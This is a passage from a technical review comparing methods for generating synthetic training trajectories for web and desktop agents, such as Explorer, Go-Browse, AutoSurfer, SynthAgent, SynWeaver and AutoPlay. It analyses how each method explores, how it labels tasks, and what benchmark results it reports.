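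If o₀ is the homepage and h_t is the history up to step t, the process is

(g₀, a₀) ~ p_propose(g, a | o₀)

(g_t, a_t) ~ p_refine(g, a | g_(t−1), h_t)

g ~ p_label(g | τ)

The tasks g₀, g₁ and so on only guide the browsing. The training data contains g, which the labeler writes last.

In one example, the agent starts on Amazon's homepage with a task about "today's deals" and ends with an instruction about one discounted router. The refiner can add the router to the task once the agent reaches a page that lists it, whereas a model proposing tasks from the homepage would have had to guess that such a router was on sale.

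### A loose intention and a late label

Explorer falls between instruction-first and retroactive collection. It has a task from the first click, as in instruction-first collection, so each action has a purpose. But the task is vague and can change, and the final instruction describes what happened. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), which sorts pipelines by whether the task exists before execution, therefore groups Explorer with NNetNav as retroactive. It also notes that only a pipeline with a fixed task can write hints for the evaluator in advance. Explorer can't give its verifier a hint to look for the router, because no one knows in advance that the episode will end there.

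Explorer's current task directly affects the next click, whereas NNetNav never gives its intermediate instructions to the browsing agent. BAGEL also feeds its labels back to an agent, but only after an episode ends.

Feeding the task back to the refiner should make the trajectory more coherent. Once the task is to find a discounted router, the refiner is more likely to open the router's page than the returns policy. Details in the task, such as the product's name and price, also come from pages the agent has seen.

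However, the first guess narrows the tasks that follow. The refiner can correct a guess that turns out to be impossible, but it has no particular reason to abandon one because it is common. If the proposer starts with today's deals, the refiner can choose a router or a kettle, but it is unlikely to end up changing the account's delivery address. Faisal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSurfer*, a method for exploring websites systematically, object that starting from the homepage can miss functions deeper in the site.

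The early actions may also fit the final instruction poorly. If the agent finds nothing suitable among the deals and then searches the whole shop, the labeler may write "Find a router with four Ethernet ports", which makes the visit to the deals page an unnecessary step.

### Two trajectories per address

Pahuja and colleagues collected 175,000 trajectories, of which the verifier accepted 94,000, or 54%. The accepted trajectories average 7.7 steps and cover 49,000 distinct URLs. Each accepted trajectory cost $0.28, or about $26,000 for all of them. If that figure includes the rejected attempts, each attempt cost about $0.15.

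The dataset averages 1.9 accepted trajectories per URL, so it covers many sites but little of each. Two trajectories of 7.7 steps can show at most about 15 different pages. On a shopping site with 200 pages, that is less than 8% of the pages, and the real figure would be lower because both trajectories start on the homepage.

Suppose, for illustration, that the proposer starts with an account-related task 10% of the time. A shop with two trajectories then has only a 19% chance of getting at least one account-related trajectory (1 − 0.9²). If the 10% rate held across all 49,000 addresses, the dataset would still contain about 9,400 such trajectories. An agent could learn from them where account menus usually are, but it would have no example of most shops' own menus. This trade-off makes sense for a general web agent but not for one that has to work on a single company's website.

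Later pipelines have made the same trade-off on a larger scale. According to Faisal and colleagues, the instruction-first pipeline FaraGen produced 145,000 trajectories across 70,000 domains, again about two per domain.

### From the dataset to a trained agent

Pahuja and colleagues trained on less than a third of the accepted trajectories. They started with 40,000 of these and removed any with more than two scrolls, which left about 30,000. Frequent scrolling can mean that an agent is lost, so the filter probably removed a lot of wandering. But it would also remove a trajectory in which the agent needed three scrolls to reach the router on a long page of deals, even if every action was necessary.

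The filter may therefore affect which tasks the agent learns, as well as how tidy the demonstrations are. *AutoSurfer* doesn't test this filter, but its results suggest that scrolling matters. Its agent never scrolls during the exploration stage, and a model trained directly on those trajectories completed 11.54% of forum tasks. A model trained on trajectories from a second stage, where the agent could scroll, completed 34.62%. The second stage also corrected the tasks and removed redundant steps, so scrolling explains only some of the gap.

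Pahuja and colleagues tested their trained agents on three benchmarks and describe the results as strong. The benchmarks measure different abilities:

- Mind2Web-Live has 104 test tasks on live websites and checks whether the agent passes through the required intermediate states. It is the closest of the three to what Explorer's data demonstrates.
- Multimodal-Mind2Web uses recorded human demonstrations. The agent predicts the next action on each recorded page, so a wrong prediction doesn't take it to a wrong page, and it never has to recover.
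- MiniWoB++ tests whether training on real websites carries over to very different interfaces.

The Mind2Web-Live result is the best of three runs. If an agent had a 20% chance of completing each of the 104 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points between runs, and its best of three runs would be about 3.3 points above its mean score on average. This gain would be smaller if some tasks were always easy and others impossible. Small leads over agents that had only one run are therefore not good evidence of a better agent.

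GPT-4o completed only 16% of Explorer's own tasks when given the finished instructions. One possible reason is that an agent given the name of a router has to find it, whereas the refiner named it after it had appeared. A discount may also have ended before the test. Or the summarizer may have written instructions that the original trajectory didn't fully carry out, and the verifier may have missed the mistake. The 16% figure doesn't distinguish difficult but valid tasks from bad labels.

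None of these results shows what refinement contributes, because Pahuja and colleagues did not train an agent on the same number of trajectories with the proposer's first task held fixed. Their ablation compares base models trained on Explorer data, and another experiment varies the amount of data. The benefit could come from refinement, the 49,000 addresses, the verifier, or the many demonstrations by a capable model.

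### Explorer on five websites

In *SynthAgent*, a rival group, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), compared Explorer with other methods under more equal conditions. They reimplemented Explorer with GPT-4.1 on the five WebArena sites and added support for logging in, because the original stops at login pages, CAPTCHAs and payments. Every method could supply up to 500 trajectories per site and take up to 30 steps per episode.

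When GPT-5.1 rated Explorer's tasks and trajectories individually from 0 to 100, the tasks scored well but the trajectories did not. GPT-5.1 also rated the diversity of a sample of 100 tasks as a whole.

| Method | Task quality | Task diversity | Trajectory quality | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-instruction | 59.3 | 69 | 41.7 | 6.3 |
| OS-Genesis | 56.9 | 65 | 52.0 | 5.1 |
| Explorer | 73.1 | 46 | 36.4 | 20.5 |
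| *SynthAgent* | 72.6 | 82 | 82.6 | 7.5 |

Explorer's high task quality is consistent with refinement filling in realistic details, and its low diversity with the homepage restricting the first guess. The diversity result was less consistent across two other judges. Explorer scored 54 with GPT-4.1, still the lowest, but 68 with Qwen3-30B, the same as self-instruction.

The refiner changed the task an average of 8.6 times per trajectory, and 68.3% of episodes ran out of steps before the agent completed the task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the constant changes, because the refiner can add another requirement whenever the agent gets close to finishing. For example, an agent that has found a discounted router might then have to compare its reviews with another router's. After inspecting the trajectories, they concluded that the problem came from the algorithm, not from a mistake in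 their implementation.

A Qwen2.5-VL-7B model fine-tuned on Explorer data completed 4.44% of WebArena test tasks, or about ten of 226. The same model scored 8.80% without fine-tuning, 13.27% when trained on OS-Genesis data, and 20.80% when trained on *SynthAgent* data. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live sites, the Explorer-trained model averaged 8.44% across three automatic judges, compared with 14.29% without fine-tuning. *AutoSurfer* reports the same Explorer scores on the four WebArena sites it covers, so its comparison is not an independent replication.

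These results are evidence against using Explorer in this way, but weaker evidence against the original dataset, because Pahuja and colleagues discarded the 46% of trajectories that their verifier rejected. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor training result to the unfinished trajectories, which suggests that at least some of them were in the training data. The step counts don't make clear whether they were. If 68.3% of episodes lasted 30 steps, they alone would bring the average to 20.5, leaving no steps for the other episodes, so the average and the percentage can't both describe the same set of full episodes.

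Some of the scores also seem to come from different tests. The untrained Qwen model's 13.71% on the shop doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 55 shop tasks. Training a second base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on Explorer data appeared to lower its success rate from 8.85% to 4.96%, but the percentages for the individual sites fit seven successes in about 141 tasks instead of 226.

The setting also removes Explorer's breadth. If a homepage suggests 20 first tasks, collecting two trajectories from it causes little repetition, but collecting 500 uses each first task about 25 times. The rerun shows that proposing tasks from the homepage is a bad way to cover one site thoroughly, but it doesn't test how well collecting two trajectories from each of 49,000 addresses would work.

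### Feasible tasks can still be poor training data

A comparison on Android phones avoids one of these problems because every method's training trajectories had to pass a verifier. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Iterative Exploration, modeled partly on Explorer. A model proposes a short subgoal from an app's home screen, an agent attempts it, and the model proposes the next subgoal from wherever the agent ended up. After up to seven subgoals, a summarizer writes one long instruction. This process is coarser than Explorer's because the task changes between subgoals, not at every action.

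Each method generated 5,000 tasks, the same agent attempted them all, and a separate copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on each method's successful attempts. Iterative Exploration produced the most feasible tasks. The agent completed 56.4% of them (roughly 2,820), compared with 21.3% (roughly 1,065) of the tasks proposed without exploring. But training on the larger set raised the model's AndroidWorld score only from 19.5% to 21.6%, while training on the smaller set raised it to 28.8%.

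Ramrakhya and colleagues think chaining short subgoals produces easier, less varied tasks. Each subgoal starts where the last one stopped, so the choices narrow as the episode goes on. Their method, *AutoPlay*, explores first and proposes many tasks afterward. It completed a smaller share of its tasks (46.0%), but its trained model reached 38.2%.

Part of this 16.6-point lead may come from the prompts. *AutoPlay* and the method without exploration both received written guidelines describing useful kinds of task, but the description of Iterative Exploration mentions none. Without the guidelines, *AutoPlay* scored 26.7%, which cuts its lead to 5.1 points and puts it below the method that didn't explore. The guidelines seem to have mattered at least as much as the order of exploring and proposing.

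### Changing the task only when it fails

*SynthAgent* comes closest to measuring what refinement itself adds, although it refines tasks less often than Explorer does. It starts with a specific task, proposed from one observed interaction as in OS-Genesis. A model revises the task only if something it requires doesn't exist, an essential detail is missing, or the agent is stuck. The agent counts as stuck after taking three actions in a row with no effect or going through the same loop twice. Each revision should stay as close as possible to the original intention. The model revised the task an average of 2.0 times per trajectory.

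In one case, the agent had to sort search results for vitamin supplements by price, but the site didn't take it to the expected subcategory. The model changed the task to identifying the product with the lowest listed price in "Health & Household". The new task was possible, but it no longer concerned vitamins, although the agent's earlier actions did.

*SynthAgent* therefore cleans up each trajectory afterward. A model that sees the final task and the whole record deletes irrelevant steps, occasionally swaps two independent ones, or discards the trajectory. In another shopping episode, it removed 19 failed attempts to use a sorting control. The cleanup doesn't run the edited sequence in the browser, so it could delete a step that a later one needs.

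Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without each of these two stages. The table shows success rates on the 226 WebArena tasks.

| | Trajectory left as recorded | Trajectory cleaned afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Task held fixed | 15.93% | 15.93% |
| Task revised after a conflict | 16.81% | 20.80% |

Revising the task added 4.9 points (eleven tasks) when the trajectories were also cleaned up, but less than one point (two tasks) when they weren't. Cleanup without revision added nothing overall. These differences are too small to establish the exact pattern, but they make sense together, because revision rescues tasks that would have been impossible and cleanup removes the actions that belonged to the old task. Explorer revises tasks but doesn't clean up trajectories, so its summarizer can write an instruction that fits the trajectory better but leaves the detours in.

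*SynWeaver* (2026) combines the two stages during the episode. When changing only the task would leave too many irrelevant earlier steps, a model edits the task and the recorded steps together. In the paper's example, the agent is looking for a review that doesn't exist. The model changes the goal to one the agent can complete and removes the steps that don't serve the new goal, so the agent continues with a history that matches its task.

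## Does remembering visited pages reduce repeated exploration?

NNetNav and Explorer start every episode on a website's start page, with no record of where earlier episodes went. Gandhi and Neubig object that independent episodes keep visiting the pages that are easiest to find. Even if one episode reaches an obscure page, the next is no more likely to reach it.

The released NNetNav data looks repetitive. Gandhi and Neubig used GPT-4o-mini to group the instructions in NNetNav and in their own data by intent. NNetNav's groups tended to be larger, particularly on the shop's admin panel, which is hard to navigate. NNetNav also had a disproportionate number of tasks on the code host and few on the forum. Similar instructions are only indirect evidence of repeated visits, because a labeler could describe different pages in similar terms.

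### Going back before exploring

Gandhi and Neubig's alternative, Go-Browse, keeps a map of each website and starts new episodes from places on it. They took the idea from Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019 for hard-to-explore Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore returns to a situation it has already reached and explores from there, rather than always playing from the beginning.

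The map in Go-Browse is a graph whose nodes are URLs and whose edges are the trajectories that lead from one URL to another. Go-Browse also keeps a frontier, a list of pages it has found but not yet explored. The outer loop takes a page from the frontier, loads it, explores it and adds any newly found pages to the list. A single visit to the returns form can therefore be enough, because a later round can start there.

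In the earlier example of the 200-page shop, trying all 9,200 controls took 36,800 actions because the program needed three clicks to return to the right page each time. Replacing those clicks with a single action that loads the page's address reduces the total to 18,400. A language model can benefit more because it may also get lost on the way. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a two-step task in 64% of attempts when it starts on the right page, but in 33% when it must first take three steps to get there.

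The order in which the program takes pages from the frontier matters too. Gandhi and Neubig explored only 20 pages per site, and give breadth-first search, which finishes every page one step from the start before going deeper, as an example of how to choose them. Their explorers proposed an average of 16 navigation tasks per page, so tasks from the start page alone could nearly fill the 20-page limit. A strict breadth-first search might therefore never reach the returns form, although the actual map did include some deeper pages.

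### From a page to its tasks

On each page, the inner loop begins by collecting tasks. A navigation explorer, an agent with up to 15 steps, clicks around to find neighboring pages. When it reaches one, it writes a task for getting there, such as opening the order history, and goes back. Two page explorers, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then look for things to do on the page itself. Claude proposed nearly twice as many tasks in half the steps, but GPT-4o proposed a wider variety of tasks that change something on the site.

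The page explorers are prompted to propose specific tasks that make sense from anywhere on the site. An agent on the front page couldn't follow "Print a receipt for this order" because it wouldn't know whose order it is or what they bought. The explorers are also told to propose tasks that a typical user would want and to avoid niche ones. This should prevent some of the aimless instructions found in NNetNav's data, but a rarely used returns form may get few tasks even when an explorer starts on it.

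Next, Claude attempts each proposed task up to three times from that page, and GPT-4o judges the result. The task stays in the dataset if any attempt succeeds. This check removed 403 tasks. According to Gandhi and Neubig, later models would otherwise have spent about 3,200 rollouts on them, and the check reduced total steps by 13%. A new page enters the frontier only if a successful attempt led to it, so the map cannot grow beyond the pages that Claude can reach.

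Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, then attempt the remaining tasks several times each. Half of their attempts start on the page where the explorer proposed the task, and the other half start on the site's start page. Attempts from the proposal page succeeded more often, especially for tasks on deep pages and for Qwen, the weaker model. Attempts from the start page are still useful because an agent working for a user will usually have to find the page itself.

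Go-Browse therefore differs from pure retroactive labeling. When its navigation explorer opens the order history and then writes a task for getting there, it describes what it has just done, as a labeler would. But the demonstrations in the dataset come from later attempts by agents that already had the instruction, not from the explorer's own clicks. OS-Genesis follows a similar order, but its labeler works from the effect of one click, while a Go-Browse explorer can keep clicking until it has enough information to write a task.

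### What the map produced

Gandhi and Neubig report collecting 3,422 unique tasks, 9,504 successful trajectories and 17,245 failed ones from 100 URLs on the five WebArena sites. Their conclusion mentions 39,000 failed trajectories, but that looks like the number of steps in the successful ones. Collection took about three weeks and cost $976, or roughly ten cents per successful trajectory. Claude accounted for almost half of the total cost.

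The total of 3,422 tasks exceeds the 3,000 allowed by the stated limit of 30 feasible tasks per URL. It may be the count before the check that rejected 403 tasks, which would leave 3,019. However, Claude stopped at its first success on each task and produced 33.9% of the successful trajectories, which implies about 3,220 feasible tasks, also more than 3,000. Most likely the limit was not strict.

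Successful trajectories average 4.1 steps, partly because many start on the right page. Failed ones average 9.1, close to the limit of ten, so most probably ran out of steps. Qwen succeeded in about 27% of its attempts, although it completes only 8.3% of WebArena's own tasks. Some of the difference must come from the starting pages, but the attempted tasks had also passed a feasibility check and may be easier.

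To test the data, Gandhi and Neubig fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the successful trajectories. They trained a second copy with the same settings on the released NNetNav data, which has 45,000 steps to their 39,000.

| WebArena success rate (%) | Untrained | NNetNav data | Go-Browse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 9.4 | 20.3 | 22.4 |
| Shop's admin panel | 7.1 | 14.3 | 25.3 |
| Forum | 7.9 | 23.7 | 30.7 |
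| Code host | 8.7 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| Map | 7.8 | 17.2 | 17.9 |
| All sites | 8.3 | 18.8 | 21.7 |

Go-Browse's overall lead is 24 tasks out of 812, and judging by the percentages, 20 of these come from the admin panel. NNetNav's data looked most repetitive there, so the result fits the objection to independent episodes. But NNetNav's data also had few forum tasks and many code-host tasks, which could also explain Go-Browse's wins on the forum and loss on the code host. Go-Browse explores the same number of pages on every site, and NNetNav could achieve a similar balance without a map by producing the same number of demonstrations for each site.

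Gandhi and Neubig checked the overall lead with a paired bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws 812 tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, and compares the two agents on each draw. The Go-Browse agent scored higher in 90.6% of 10,000 draws, and the p-value was 0.094, so its lead is not significant at the usual 5% level. The improvement over the untrained model is much clearer (p < 0.001). The test does not account for random variation between training runs, since only one model was trained on each dataset.

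Stronger models, rather than the map, could also account for some or all of Go-Browse's lead over NNetNav. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completes 45.4% of WebArena tasks, proposed most of the Go-Browse tasks and supplied a third of the demonstrations. Nobody ran NNetNav with Claude.

Two other results are more directly relevant to the map. The first is that the trained Go-Browse agent tended to visit pages with longer addresses on tasks that only it completed. In successful trajectories, it opened the page for editing a product ten times, while the NNetNav agent opened it once. However, a page with a long address doesn't necessarily take many clicks to reach. One of the admin panel's addresses has 12 parts because it lists several settings.

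The second is an experiment that varied only the number of pages from which exploration started, with 30 proposed tasks per site in every case. Across the five sites, exploration reached 183 different URLs with one starting page per site, 214 with five, and 260 with 15. This is the best evidence that returning to known pages widens coverage, at least as measured by URLs. But 15 starting pages per site add up to 75 URLs, compared with five when there is one per site. If the totals include starting pages, these could account for up to 70 of the 77 additional URLs. Gandhi and Neubig did not train agents on these smaller collections.

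The Go-Browse agent's advantage mostly disappears on unfamiliar websites. On Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, it completed 16 and the NNetNav agent completed 12, while GPT-4o-mini, which trails the Go-Browse agent on WebArena, completed 28. The Go-Browse agent led the NNetNav agent by three percentage points on sites that resemble those in WebArena, but the NNetNav agent did better on the other sites, mainly on easy tasks. Exploring one shopping site in detail may help an agent on another shopping site, but there is little reason to expect it to help on an airline's site.

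### Keeping the route as well as the page

Go-Browse uses its map mainly to decide where to start. AutoSurfer, by Faisal and colleagues, also uses the route to a page when writing and solving tasks. It keeps a queue of pages, each with the list of actions that led to it. GPT-4.1 lists the short tasks that a page's controls allow, such as running a search, and AutoSurfer performs them one by one. If an action opens a new page, AutoSurfer adds it to the end of the queue with its own list of actions. It takes pages from the front, so it explores breadth-first.

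AutoSurfer also avoids some repetition within and between pages. It carries the tasks it has already found from page to page, so it doesn't need to try the same search box on each one. *Branch-and-Browse* (2026), an agent for carrying out given tasks, similarly shares a memory of explored actions between sessions. AutoSurfer uses GPT-4.1 to separate fixed controls from changing content, such as a list of products, and then tries every eligible fixed control but only a few products, since the products all lead to the same type of page.

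Menus need separate treatment because their options are hidden at first. When an action leaves the program on the same page but changes its appearance moderately, GPT-4.1 looks for new options. The program tries these and repeats the process for any submenus. It then keeps only the complete sequences, such as clicking the profile name and then "Settings".

GPT-4.1 labels the whole trajectory retroactively. If the program has navigated to a forum list, clicked "Create forum", entered a name and a description, and clicked "Create", GPT-4.1 reads the full sequence and can write the instruction "Create a new forum". A second agent then produces the demonstration by carrying out the instruction with the recorded route as a hint. AutoSurfer discards the task if this agent fails or takes more than 30 steps.

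This second run can also remove steps that the instruction doesn't need. One task was to view all the comments on a post titled "New Spider-Man Image Leaked". The recorded route included editing the post, commenting on it and replying to a comment. The second agent only searched for the post and read the page. Training on the recorded route would have taught an agent to edit posts when a user wants to read comments.

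Faisal and colleagues tested the method on 194 WebArena tasks, excluding the map site. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same training settings as *SynthAgent*, the strongest competing method, which revises tasks and cleans up trajectories.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.36 |
| OS-Genesis | 26 | 13.40 |
| *SynthAgent* | 38 | 19.59 |
| AutoSurfer, one model per site | 46 | 23.71 |
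| AutoSurfer, one model for all sites | 47 | 24.23 |

The task counts are calculated from the percentages, though the untrained model's score doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. GPT-4.1, which did the exploring, completed 50 of the same tasks, so the small trained models come close to it. The site-specific models completed eight more tasks than *SynthAgent*, and five of those eight are on the forum, which has only 26 test tasks.

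The results don't show how much the queue contributes, because AutoSurfer and *SynthAgent* also differ in how they handle menus, what the labeler reads and what hints the second agent gets. Changing only the exploration would require giving *SynthAgent*'s later stages the pages from AutoSurfer's queue. Faisal and colleagues didn't compare AutoSurfer with Go-Browse or NNetNav. They found AutoSurfer's instructions somewhat more diverse than those of OS-Genesis and *SynthAgent*, scoring 0.78 against 0.75 for both, on a scale where higher values mean the sentences are less similar in meaning.

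Breadth-first exploration is incomplete even when the queue is empty, because the prompts exclude actions that a shop's customers take, such as logging in, changing an account, paying and using date pickers. These rules make sense because the program could otherwise spend money or lock itself out.

### Learning a website before proposing tasks

*SynWeaver* uses its map to train the model that proposes tasks. A crawler first explores the website by depth-first search, following one branch to its end before trying the next. Returning to an earlier state takes time in a browser, and this order requires fewer returns than breadth-first search. To go back, the crawler closes a newly opened tab or uses the browser's back button. If neither works, it repeats the shortest known route from the start page.

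Gemini 3 Flash turns the map into 3,500 training examples. The tasks include describing a page, answering a question about it, explaining what a button does, predicting what an action will change, and identifying which action caused a change between two screenshots. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, answered 74.5% of 200 test questions correctly before this training and 89.0% afterward. The questions covered the same five WebArena sites but only interactions missing from the maps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.5% without this training.

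The trained model then proposes tasks from recorded clicks, much as the labeler does in OS-Genesis. Knowing the website should help it avoid proposing tasks that the site doesn't support. When *SynWeaver* replaced this model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the final agent's success rate on 226 WebArena tasks fell from 19.91% (45 tasks) to 17.70% (40 tasks). This difference is small, and on the shop the agent did better with Gemini's proposals. Still, the proposals from an 8-billion-parameter model with knowledge of the site were overall at least as useful as those from a much stronger model without it.

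The map itself made a larger difference. When the clicks came from a random walk instead of the map, the agent completed 35 tasks, ten fewer than with the full method. Unlike the AutoSurfer results, this comparison changes how the data covers the website and keeps the later stages.

Knowledge of the website also helps the agent directly, since the agent starts from the same trained model. An agent trained only on the demonstrations completed 42 tasks, compared with 45 for one that had learned about the sites first. For fairness, *SynWeaver* started every method from a model that had learned about the sites. That model completed 14.16% of tasks without further training. It scored the same after training on 1,000 NNetNav trajectories, 17.26% after training on NNetNav's full released dataset, and 16.81% after training on *SynthAgent* data. The comparison between methods doesn't isolate the effect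 of exploration, because newer Gemini models collected the *SynWeaver* data. It also leaves out Go-Browse, so nobody has tested the two kinds of map against each other.

### One address, many states

Go-Browse treats each URL as one place, but a web application can look and behave very differently at the same URL. The shop's cart, for example, may have the same URL whether it is empty or has items in it. If Go-Browse explores the cart while it is empty, it takes that URL off the frontier. When an agent later adds an organizer to the cart, the URL is no longer new, so Go-Browse doesn't explore the cart with the item in a separate round.

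Loading an address may also fail to restore what made the page worth visiting. A half-completed returns form will usually be blank again. But changes stored on the website remain, so if an earlier agent has canceled the only order, the returns form will load but there will be nothing to return.

*SynWeaver* gives an idea of how many states a memory of URLs can miss. When an action leaves the URL unchanged, its crawler compares the accessibility trees from before and after the action, and if these differ too much, a vision-language model compares the screenshots. The crawler recorded 646 states at 169 URLs on the shop's admin panel (an average of 3.8 per URL) and 426 states at 153 URLs on the code host (2.8 per URL). Some of the extra states may be the same page scrolled further down, so a memory of URLs probably misses fewer functions than these figures suggest.

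Covering the extra states doesn't necessarily make the agent much better. The standard *SynWeaver* dataset samples only some of the recorded transitions on these two sites. Adding trajectories based on all the others more than doubled the dataset, from 826 to 1,755, but the agent completed only two more tasks. Another 826 trajectories, generated by proposing further tasks for transitions already in the map, led to seven more completed tasks. This second addition covered all five sites, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an agent can learn more from several different tasks in the same place than from one task in every place.

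Even this finer comparison can miss a state that matters. The crawler ignores digits when it compares accessibility trees, so that a changing counter doesn't make every page look new. If clicking "Add to cart" changes only the number beside the cart icon from 0 to 1, the crawler will treat the page as unchanged.

A rule against repeated clicks can make this worse. Once the crawler has clicked a button, it skips later buttons with the same type, name and text. If it clicks "Check out" while the cart is empty, it won't click the button again after adding items, so the map may not include a working checkout.

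A recorded route like AutoSurfer's can restore more than an address can. To reach the full cart, the program could repeat the actions "add the organizer" and "open the cart". But repeating actions also repeats their effects, so a second run may put two organizers in the cart, and a route that includes posting a comment will post it again. Researchers can prevent this on a self-hosted copy of a website by restoring the database before each run, but they can't do that on a live shop.

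Remembering pages by URL also has the opposite weakness, since many URLs can lead to the same function. A thousand product pages may each have their own URL but share the same buttons. Go-Browse has no rule for merging such pages and relies on its explorers to prefer pages with useful new tasks. If ten of the 20 pages it explored on the shop were product pages, half of its exploration there would go to variations on "Add to cart", even though it never visited the same URL twice.

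## What is harder about exploring desktop software?

Go-Browse can return to a page by loading its URL, but most states of a desktop application have no such address. Suppose an agent has opened a spreadsheet, selected a column of prices and opened the "Format" menu. To try another option from that menu later, it has to repeat those actions or restore a saved copy of the whole computer.

### Getting back to a state

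Repeating actions is expensive in breadth-first exploration, which requires many returns to earlier states. If it restarts before every new action on a path of d actions, it replays

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (d − 1) = d(d − 1)/2

actions in total. A path of 16 actions therefore costs 120 replayed ones.

As on a website, changes from earlier episodes can also make the same actions give different results. One episode may have deleted the price column and saved the file, so the same clicks now select a column of dates. Or it may have changed the decimal separator from a point to a comma, which can affect every spreadsheet the program opens afterward.

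Researchers deal with this by running the desktop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory and disk they can save as a snapshot and load again. Loading a snapshot undoes changes to files and settings, but it can't unsend an email or reverse a change to an online account.

*OS-Wizard*, which Liu and colleagues built to collect trajectories in specialized software, combines snapshots with replay. It saves every state one action from the start and about a fifth of the states two actions away, preferring those that follow a large change on the screen. To reach any other state, it loads the nearest saved state on the path and replays the remaining actions. It compares each screen with the recorded one and retries a failed step up to ten times.

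Snapshots alone reduced the average number of replayed actions only from 15.7 to 14.2, which makes sense because a snapshot taken one or two actions from the start saves at most two actions of replay. Most of the improvement came from following each path to its end once it stops branching, instead of leaving it and coming back. This cut the average to 2.7.

### What an empty spreadsheet hides

If a program explores a spreadsheet application by clicking, starting from an empty document, its screenshots show almost nothing of what the functions do. "Sort" has no rows to reorder, "Filter" has no rows to hide, a chart has no data to plot, and "Bold" has no text to change.

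Now suppose the exploration program starts with a spreadsheet of 40 orders from an online shop, with a product, a department and a price in each row. If it clicks on a price and then on "Sort", the whole table changes, and a labeler can write "Sort the orders by price." To get here from an empty spreadsheet, the program would have to fill 120 cells, which it can't do if it can only click.

Many functions also depend on what the user has selected. The application may offer number formats for a cell but legends and axis titles for a chart, so the exploration program has to try different selections as well as different controls.

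Some selections require dragging, which is much harder to do by chance than clicking. If the screen shows 30 rows and 15 columns, a random click can land on any of 450 cells, but a random drag from one cell to another has 450 × 449 = 202,050 possibilities. Four of these select a particular block of prices and departments, one starting from each corner, so the chance of selecting it is about one in 50,500. A program that picks from a list of visible elements will also never press a keyboard shortcut, because a shortcut isn't an element on the screen.

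Tasks that span applications multiply the possibilities again. With 13 applications, there are 78 pairs to explore. To email an order total to a colleague, an agent has to find the total, switch to the email program and enter the number there. If it copies and pastes the total, the number is briefly only on the clipboard, which screenshots normally don't show.

### Pairing applications with real files

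A short exploration that can't edit anything can only reveal what its starting state makes available, so the diversity of starting states limits the tasks it can produce. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the diversity of executable starting states ultimately limits how far training can scale, because every meaningful task has to arise from one of them. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an agent can create content such as a table of orders itself, and with code it could do so in a single action.

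OS-Helix creates starting states by combining applications with real files. A graph links each file type to the applications that can open it, so a PowerPoint file can start a session in either LibreOffice Impress or WPS Presentation. Two spreadsheet programs that could each open the same 500 files would give 1,000 starting states without anyone designing them one by one.

In each session, an exploring model receives the starting screenshot, a tutorial and a record of the functions tried in earlier sessions with that application. It can only open things, click, scroll and stop. It then writes a realistic instruction and the conditions for success. A second model writes a check of the final state. The pipeline rejects any check that the untouched starting state passes, which should filter out many tasks that are already complete at the start.

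Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each task, using both the interface and code. The instruction covers a whole task and is written after exploration but before the training actions are recorded. As in Go-Browse, the demonstrations don't include the explorer's own clicks. The exploring model doesn't type or drag, so it has to predict the results of most edits rather than observe them.

Yang and colleagues obtained about 9,000 instructions and 31,000 successful training samples. After reinforcement learning, their 27-billion-parameter model completed 66.44% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. That score also reflects the use of code and the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much the real files helped.

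### Many tasks from one exploration

*AutoPlay* also explores first and writes whole-task instructions before recording any training trajectories. Ramrakhya and colleagues give the explorer an application's name and a general instruction to find all of the application's features and stored data. After each round, GPT-4o summarizes the explorer's actions and the data it encountered, and the explorer reads these summaries before the next round.

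Five rounds of exploration in each of 13 applications on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, produced 65 trajectories. These were the basis for about 10,000 tasks, or roughly 150 per trajectory. A labeler that wrote one instruction per trajectory would have produced only 65. An agent built on GPT-4o attempted the tasks, and about 3,500 of its trajectories passed the verifier.

The prompt for writing tasks allows the model to propose editing, copying or deleting only something that appears in the screenshots. If nothing suitable exists, the instruction must ask the agent to create it first. For example, the model could propose deleting the order for a utensil organizer if the table of orders is open, but with an empty sheet it would have to propose entering that order and then deleting it. The second task is feasible, but the model has to imagine what a realistic table would contain without help from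 the screenshots.

The training improved desktop performance, though from a low starting point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on OSWorld rose from 3.7% to 11.4%, and the 72-billion-parameter version's rose from 4.4% to 14.5%. The paper's abstract gives the largest desktop gain as 10.9 points, while its results table gives 10.1. Ramrakhya and colleagues collected the data in applications that OSWorld also uses, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform on unfamiliar software.

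The ablations described earlier, which removed exploration or the written guidelines, used only Android, so the desktop improvement could come mainly from imitating GPT-4o's successful attempts.

When collecting spreadsheet demonstrations, the GPT-4o agent could fill cells with a single command instead of clicking on each one and typing. According to the main text, the trained model can't use such commands, but an appendix lists this one among its actions. If the main text is right, some of the spreadsheet demonstrations may rely on a command the trained model can't use.

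AutoPlay also struggled to produce tasks that involve several applications, command-line scripts or web searches. Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the guidelines for desktop tasks. The exploration may also contribute, since its instruction names one application and its memory covers only that one. An explorer that studies the spreadsheet and the email program separately may never encounter a reason to use them together.

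### Learning from tutorials in specialized software

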